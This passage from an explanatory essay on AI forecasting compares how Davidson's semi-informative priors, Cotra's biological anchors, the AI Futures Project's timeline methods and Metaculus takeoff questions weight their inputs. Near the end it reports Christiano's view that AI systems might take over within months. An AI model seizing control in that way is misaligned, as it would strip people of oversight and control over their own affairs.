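Adopting only Ben's weights raises Asha's forecast by three points, and adopting only his estimate for evolution raises it by eleven. Both fall far short of the 37-point gap, because giving evolution more weight has a large effect only when its estimated probability is also high. They should settle the estimate first, since arguing about the weights would be mostly wasted effort until they do.

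Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have done something similar with their model of AI progress. One of them traced his disagreement with his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo to particular inputs. The most important input for the period after AI takes over coding was how fast AI systems improve at judging which research is worth doing. He thought much of the remaining gap for the earlier period was "a pure vibes-level difference", because Kokotajlo felt that extrapolating from coding agents led to full automation in 2027 or 2028. Identifying that difference is useful too, because it shows which part of the disagreement the model does not capture.

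### Tom Davidson's estimate of when general AI arrives

Published forecasts of takeoff rarely list their classes and weights, but some forecasts of when AI will arrive do. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined general AI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly figures on AI research, such as the number of researchers and the computing power in use, and the news that general AI did not exist yet. He then asked what that person should expect.

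Davidson's most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the field would have succeeded in its first year. He chose it using reference classes, of which Epoch AI lists four: ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 and that could transform society, past technologies that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. He favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. With one virtual success, the central value gives about an even chance of general AI within the first 300 years of trying.

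The rest of the calculation extends Laplace's rule. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year falls from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The chance of failing in all sixteen years to 2036 is 363/379, so the chance of success by then is about 4%. Epoch AI's summary gives 4% as the first-trial probability, but in Davidson's report it is the chance of success by 2036. The failures change the estimate only a little, because 64 years without success would not surprise someone who expected the work to take centuries.

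Davidson also tried counting progress in other units. Computing power and the number of researchers were both growing quickly, so defining a trial by either one fits many more trials into the years before 2036. His estimates of the chance of general AI by 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | First-trial probability 1/1,000 a year | 1/300 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
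| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the computing power behind the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He gave each of these definitions an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that general AI is impossible. With the central estimates, the weighted average is 0.3 × (4 + 8 + 15) = 8.1%, close to his overall figure of about 8%. His actual calculation also gave some weight to a later starting date and revised the weights according to how well each model had predicted the failures so far. With a 1956 start, the probability of 64 failures was 82% under the calendar-year model and 100% if general AI is impossible. The odds of impossibility against the calendar-year model therefore move from 1:3 to about 1:2.5. The change is modest because failure was likely in both cases.

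The report's weights have a clear meaning. They are probabilities, which Davidson updates with Bayes's rule, and some of the probability goes to the possibility that general AI is impossible. He doesn't claim that AI research is literally a series of independent trials, though, so each weight is the probability that a model is a good enough description, not that it is true.

Davidson's report does less well on the independence of its reasons. He says he set the weights "using intuition" and sometimes adjusted his inputs after judging whether the resulting probability looked reasonable. He was trying to make his judgements about inputs and outputs agree, which is a respectable method in philosophy, but it means readers can't treat the 8% as independent evidence that the chance is around 8%.

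Davidson's sensitivity check is excellent. He published low and high versions of every input, with results from 1% to 18%, and an online tool for trying others. In his tables, changing only the weights on the trial definitions and on impossibility from his low to his high values moves a simple average of the central estimates from 4.4% to 9.6%. Keeping those weights at their central values and changing only the first-trial probability moves it from 1.5% to 13.8%. As with Asha and Ben, what the classes imply matters more than how the models are weighted. Davidson makes a similar point: anyone who goes below about 5% must have expected, before AI research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years to succeed.

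Davidson designed his method so that almost nothing observed about AI can change the weights, except whether general AI has arrived. In its 2022 summary of the report, Epoch AI listed as a weakness that the near-term probabilities were too high, because existing systems were nowhere near general AI. After four more years of progress, many forecasters would call them too low. Davidson meant his 8% probability of general AI by 2036 as a starting point to update with other evidence. Raising it to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 11.5, so a forecaster who thinks recent AI systems provide that much evidence can accept his report and still give general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036.

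### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, used evidence about how AI works. In a 2020 report she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, then projected when somebody could afford it. Nobody knew the amount, so she took several estimates from biology, called them anchors, and weighted them:

| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Weight |
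|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take seconds | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, on tasks of intermediate length | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, on tasks that take years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
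| Evolution | All the computation in animals' brains since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor implies | 10% |

Cotra's evolution anchor is based only on the total computation that natural selection used. Unlike the evolution class, it ignores how suddenly human intelligence appeared. Cotra included it because developers with enough computation to rerun the whole search should be able to find intelligence without understanding it, which makes the anchor something like an upper limit. Critics doubted that it is a true limit, because a rerun would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. Cotra acknowledged that such simulations would need much more computation than storing text or running an Atari game.

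Her weights have a clear meaning, since each is the probability that a particular estimate is about right, and she included a 10% catch-all. But the catch-all covers only the possibility that she had underestimated the computation needed, so it can only make the forecast later. Yudkowsky argued that the method was flawed partly because he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920. A new approach might need far less computation than her anchors, and the catch-all doesn't allow for that.

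In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander found that the Bio Anchors report's weights, which had attracted much of the criticism, hardly mattered because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date, so the report easily passes the usual check on weights.

Cotra's median date, in the 2050s, was still wrong by the standards of 2026. Alexander describes current forecasts as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The main error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later measured about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition systems, in which the computation required halved every 16 months, a rate of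 about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she suspected that narrow tasks with clear benchmarks improve faster than a general one would. Later research found that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and image recognition was by then an easy task.

A simplified calculation shows why the growth rate mattered more than the anchors. Alexander describes the distance to general AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, Cotra expected computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6 times a year, while the measured rate was 10.7 times. Growing by a factor of a trillion takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the measured one. Making an anchor ten times larger delays the date by less than two years, even at the slower rate. In 2025, John Crox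 made a similar correction to a 2023 model by Davidson that had extended Cotra's, and the forecast moved to 2030.

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component of her model. Citing this, the pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that she had used single values instead of ranges for important inputs, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. The sensitivity question should therefore cover every input, starting with the ones the forecaster has researched least.

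The anchors do well on the question about observations, because later AI systems could rule some of them out. Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not become general. Removing its 20% weight and rescaling the rest raises the medium horizon from 30% to 37.5%, and evolution and the catch-all from 10% to 12.5% each. This update is correct, but it moves the forecast later even though AI was advancing faster than Cotra had expected. Changing the weights can't correct an error in an input that all the anchors share.

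Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. By November 2026 she was working at METR, which had just published an investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She has revised her views a good deal, as a forecaster should when a shared input turns out to be wrong.

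Alexander credits Yudkowsky with being broadly right that AI would come before 2050. Yudkowsky had argued that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones. The new approach he thought might bring AI has not appeared, but existing methods have done well so far, and computation has predicted progress much as Cotra assumed. Alexander is unsure whether Cotra's average came out close to the most plausible anchor because her method works or by luck, and one forecast isn't enough to tell.

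### The AI Futures Project's three methods

A more recent example combines methods instead of reference classes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. Each author then weights the methods, and their model combines the results in a weighted mixture.

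They explain the weights by the quality of each method, with reasons that would hold whatever dates the methods gave. Uplift gets the most weight because they have a clearer idea of what level of uplift would count as an automated coder, and because its growth looks closer to exponential. Task length is easier to measure, but nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to manage.

The meaning of the weights is less clear. Technology and evolution are rival accounts of AI, but the three methods estimate the same date from different data, so in principle all of them could be roughly right. They are more like several forecasters answering one question, and the weights are judgements of how reliable each method is rather than probabilities that it alone is right.

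All three methods gave similar dates, so changing the weights barely moves the forecast. Kokotajlo saw the agreement as some reason for more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs before working out the results. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but they admit they might have been subconsciously biased. They also say that Lifland saw the output of a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. The methods share a model of how computing power and research turn into better AI. If that model is wrong, all three dates could be wrong in the same direction, as happened to Cotra's anchors.

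The simplified uplift calculation is easy to check. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles engineers' speed, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Changed input | Months until an automated coder |
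|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required speed-up of 32 times, the full model's median | 25 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Current speed-up of 4 times, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |
| Current speed-up of 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study | 44 |

The required speed-up, which makes uplift seem attractive, affects the date fairly little. The current speed-up matters far more, but sources disagree about it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate it, while METR thinks its own study underestimated it because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

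The group's record shows how much such inputs can change. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. By April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had reduced the task length he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That reason was itself an impression of how close the goal was, so it is hardly independent of the forecast it supports.

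The group does better than Davidson or Cotra on the question about observations, because its published scenario makes dated predictions that people can check every few months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Kokotajlo uses this result as a further check on the three methods, and he moved his forecast a month earlier because of it.

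Halstead, one of the model's authors, also adjusted its output for what it might leave out, lowering the chance of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. This is roughly equivalent to giving between a tenth and a seventh of the weight to a catch-all in which no automated coder arrives by 2035. Lifland had made the same kind of adjustment to an earlier model, moving its date for a similar milestone from late 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date was closer.

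None of this prevented a large revision three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the current acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. One new measurement had moved the forecast much further than any change in the August weights could have. That is a reason to give less weight to agreement between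 methods that share assumptions.

### The Metaculus question on Christiano's test

The forecasting site Metaculus has hosted the question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output*, which is about takeoff itself, since 2018. It uses Christiano's test, so a "yes" means a gradual takeoff. The community gave "yes" 69% in 2022 and 57% in October 2025, the latest value found, which leaves 43% for an abrupt takeoff.

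The figure deserves less weight than the number of forecasters suggests. A December 2024 copy of the page also shows 57%, with 221 forecasters. By October 2025, after the Olympiad gold medals, the headline probability was the same and only one more forecaster had joined.

The wording of the question also matters. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asks whether this will happen before 2050, and in October 2025 the community gave it a 43% chance. Any takeoff before 2050, gradual or abrupt, would make the answer yes, since a one-year doubling also completes a four-year one. The chance of a takeoff by then is therefore at most 43%, so the 57% must either be conditional on a takeoff happening or include takeoffs after 2050. If it is conditional, the two figures together imply at most a 25% chance of a gradual takeoff by 2050 and at most an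 18% chance of an abrupt one. This is only a rough check because different people answered the two questions.

A related question, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), stood at 61%. Christiano expects the same pattern at both speeds. The similar figures suggest forecasters see little difference between the two speeds.

Most of the six checks don't apply to a crowd forecast, because it publishes no classes or weights. The forecast does pass one check, because Metaculus fixed the definition of a gradual takeoff years in advance. A forecaster using the running example would have to raise evolution's weight from 0.37 to 0.58 to move from the 2022 figure of a 31% chance of an abrupt takeoff to 43%. The Metaculus figures don't show whether its forecasters did something like this, changed their minds about what evolution implies, or never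 considered evolution.

Recent forecasts of when AI will arrive also affect how likely an abrupt takeoff is. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that the world was on pace for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. An early takeoff need not be abrupt, but it leaves little time for output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. If output grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026 and first doubled within a single year in 2029, the takeoff would count as gradual only if output grew by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. If the one-year doubling came in 2033 instead, growth of 19% a year from 2029 to 2032 would be enough. Slow adoption could still delay the one-year doubling. A forecaster who expects both early arrival and fast adoption should put the probability of an abrupt takeoff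 above the estimate from the two classes, because neither class accounts for the date.
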